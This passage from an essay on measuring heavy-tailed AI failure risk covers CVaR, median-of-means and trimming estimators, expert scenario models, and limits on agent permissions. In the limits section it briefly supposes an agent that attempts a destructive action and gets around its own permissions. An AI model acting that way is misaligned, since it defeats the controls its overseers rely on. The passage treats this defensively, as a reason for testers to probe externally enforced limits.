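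When α is 1 or below, CVaR is infinite because the mean is. Chen and Wang point out that an infinite CVaR is hard to interpret as the amount of capital a company should hold. *A multivariate piecing-together approach with an application to operational loss data* (2012) fits tails to two series of real business losses, with results that correspond to tail indexes of about 1.22 and 0.98. CVaR is therefore finite for the first series but infinite for the second. Any CVaR calculated from a sample of the second series would still be finite, so the true value could not be recognized as infinite from that figure alone.

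One substitute is median shortfall, the median of the losses beyond the cutoff, which is always finite. For the worst 5%, it is the level that 2.5% of losses exceed, so making the very worst losses a thousand times larger would not change it. If losses have a known ceiling, *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) calculates a finite CVaR from the fitted tail and the ceiling, in much the same way as the shadow mean for wars.

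Another approach is to fit the tail above a lower cutoff, where there are more data, and extrapolate. A high cutoff leaves too few observations for a stable estimate, but a low one includes ordinary losses that don't follow the tail's shape, which biases the estimate. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) derives a correction for this bias, which improved the estimates considerably in simulations. The method assumes a finite mean, and it can't detect a change in the tail beyond the data, such as the runaway responses in the RareTrap experiment.

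### Whether a better estimator would help

Statisticians have developed alternatives to the sample mean for heavy-tailed data. One of the simplest is the median-of-means, which Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, describe as follows:

1. Divide the observations into k blocks of equal size.
2. Calculate the ordinary average of each block.
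3. Take the median of those averages.

Suppose nine failures have severities of 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 400. The averages of each consecutive block of three are 1.3, 2 and 134, so the median-of-means is 2. The ordinary average is about 46.

An extreme value can distort the average of its own block, but the median of the block averages has a large error only if at least half of those averages do. If each of the k averages has at most a one in four chance of a large error, the chance that at least half of them have one is at most e^(−k/8). For 99% confidence, Lugosi and Mendelson's formula for data with infinite variance gives 43 blocks.

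This makes very large errors much less likely. Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, compare error bounds for the two methods. Suppose the average 1.5th power of the data's distance from the mean is finite but the variance may not be. Reducing the chance that the error exceeds the bound from at most 1 in 10 to at most 1 in 1,000 then makes the bound about 22 times as wide for the ordinary average, but only about 1.4 times as wide for the median-of-means.

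But both bounds shrink at the same rate as the sample grows, n^(−(1−1/α)), and Lugosi and Mendelson show that no estimator can improve on this rate in general. The argument resembles the proof of the Bahadur–Savage theorem. Suppose two systems differ only in a failure with probability about 1/n. There is a good chance that this failure won't occur in n uses of either system, so any estimator will often give both systems the same answer. With a tail index of α, the failure can have a severity of about n^(1/α), so the true means can differ by about n^(1/α)/n, which is the same slow rate. *Information Lower Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation* (2024) reaches a very similar limit by another technique.

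The median-of-means also has a serious drawback for harm, which is never negative. Most block averages fall below the true mean, so their median almost always does too. Suppose a tester has 4,300 failures whose severities follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2, and divides them into 43 blocks of 100. The true mean severity is 6, but the median-of-means will usually be near 4, while the ordinary average of the same failures will typically be about 5. The median-of-means avoids the ordinary average's occasional huge overestimates, but it nearly always gives a larger underestimate.

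Trimming has a similar effect. At α = 1.2, the worst 5% of failures do 61% of the harm, so an average that always drops them stays far too low however much data the tester collects. Better versions trim a share that shrinks as the sample grows. Lugosi and Mendelson analyse one that replaces extreme values with cutoffs estimated from separate data, rather than deleting them. At 99% confidence, the cutoffs lie about 36 observations from each end of that data, whatever its size. Their guarantee requires a finite variance.

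Trimming makes sense if the largest values are likely to be mistakes, such as a loss of $1,000 entered as $1 million. Even then, checking the few largest records by hand would be better, because if they are correct, they contain most of the information about expected harm.

The limit on estimators applies when testers know little about the tail. The Pareto fit described earlier converges faster because it assumes a shape for the tail, and that assumption has to come from outside the sample.

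### Scenario models with expert estimates

A scenario model brings in outside information directly. The modeller describes one way severe harm could occur, breaks it into steps, and asks experts for the probability of each step and a range for the loss. A computer can then draw values from those ranges many thousands of times to produce a distribution of losses.

Trout and colleagues want insurers and governments to commission such models for AI catastrophes, because models based on past losses can't keep up with the technology. The scenarios they propose include the failure of a shared supplier and failures that arise only when many agents interact. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* presents a metric meant to quantify the real-world risk from AI models that could help novices, especially in biosecurity.

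Suppose experts think there is a 2% chance each year that a provider releases a defective update, and a 30% chance that a defective update reaches customers before anyone notices. The yearly probability of a loss is then 0.6%. They put the median loss at $1 million, with a 5% chance that it exceeds $10 million. If losses are lognormal, the mean loss is about $2.7 million and the expected loss is about $16,000 a year.

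A second group of experts agrees on everything except the 5% level, which it puts at $100 million. This raises the mean loss to about $50 million and the expected loss to $302,000 a year. Neither group has data to support its upper figure, yet that figure changes the result by a factor of 19. The main objection to scenario models is that they can turn a guess into a number that looks like a measurement. Running the simulation more times reduces its random error but doesn't make the guess more accurate.

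Experts can also disagree about which consequences to count. Trout and colleagues suggest that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off an economic slowdown. Including the slowdown would multiply the estimated severity by 20 or more. Models also omit scenarios that nobody has thought of.

Still, a tester who leaves out a severe failure because it hasn't happened yet has in effect estimated its expected loss at zero. The assumptions in a scenario model are at least explicit, so other people can dispute them. The model is most useful for finding which assumption matters most, and its result should be a range. In the example, that would be $16,000 to $302,000, and the next step would be to investigate how large the loss could get.

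### Limiting what a system can affect

Instead of estimating the tail, one can shorten it, as Taleb recommends. For an AI agent, this could mean spending limits, restricted permissions, or backups that make deletions reversible.

If harm is limited to 100 units per failure and α = 1.2, mean severity falls from 6 to about 4. Estimating that mean with a standard error of 10% then takes about 510 failures, compared with 2,700 for a limit of 1,000 units. The data look much like data with the highest values trimmed to 100, but the limit prevents the severe harm, whereas trimming only removes it from the average.

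Limiting the harm each system can do doesn't prevent a large total when many systems share a defect. If 5,000 companies each use an agent based on the same model, and each agent can do at most 1,000 units of harm, one defect in the model could still cause 5 million units. This is a realistic concern because a few providers supply most deployments. Releasing updates to a few customers at a time limits how many a defect can reach, provided that someone detects the problem before the next group receives the update. Insurance limits and exclusions don't reduce the total harm, because they cap only what the insurer pays.

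Limits also make systems less useful. An agent that can't delete files can't free up storage, and one that needs approval for every payment saves less work. A developer may loosen a limit after months without an incident, although so short a record is weak evidence about rare failures. The limit can also fail together with the system. If the flaw that makes an agent attempt a destructive action also leads it to find a way around its permissions, the limit won't stop that action. Limits enforced outside the agent, such as a check on a bank's server, are safer in this respect, but testers should attack them directly instead of waiting for ordinary use to reveal a gap.

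### When a simple rate is enough

An error rate is often the best measure for frequent errors that do little harm. If two systems' errors do about the same harm on average, evaluators can compare the systems without scoring severity, which avoids the expense of scoring and the mistakes judges make.

Estimating an error rate also takes less data than estimating mean harm. Let c be the standard deviation of severity among failures divided by its mean. When failures are uncommon, estimating mean harm to a given relative precision takes about 1 + c² times as many uses as estimating the error rate. If the standard deviation is half the mean, c is 0.5 and estimating mean harm takes only 25% more uses. For Assistant B, c is about 29, so the tester would need over 800 times as many uses.

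When c is small, the rate and the mean usually lead to the same decision, so whichever is easier to measure is fine. But c looks small in any sample without severe failures, so a known limit on the harm one error can do is better evidence that it is small. That limit can stop holding when the use changes, for example when an agent starts running code on a live database without a programmer's review.
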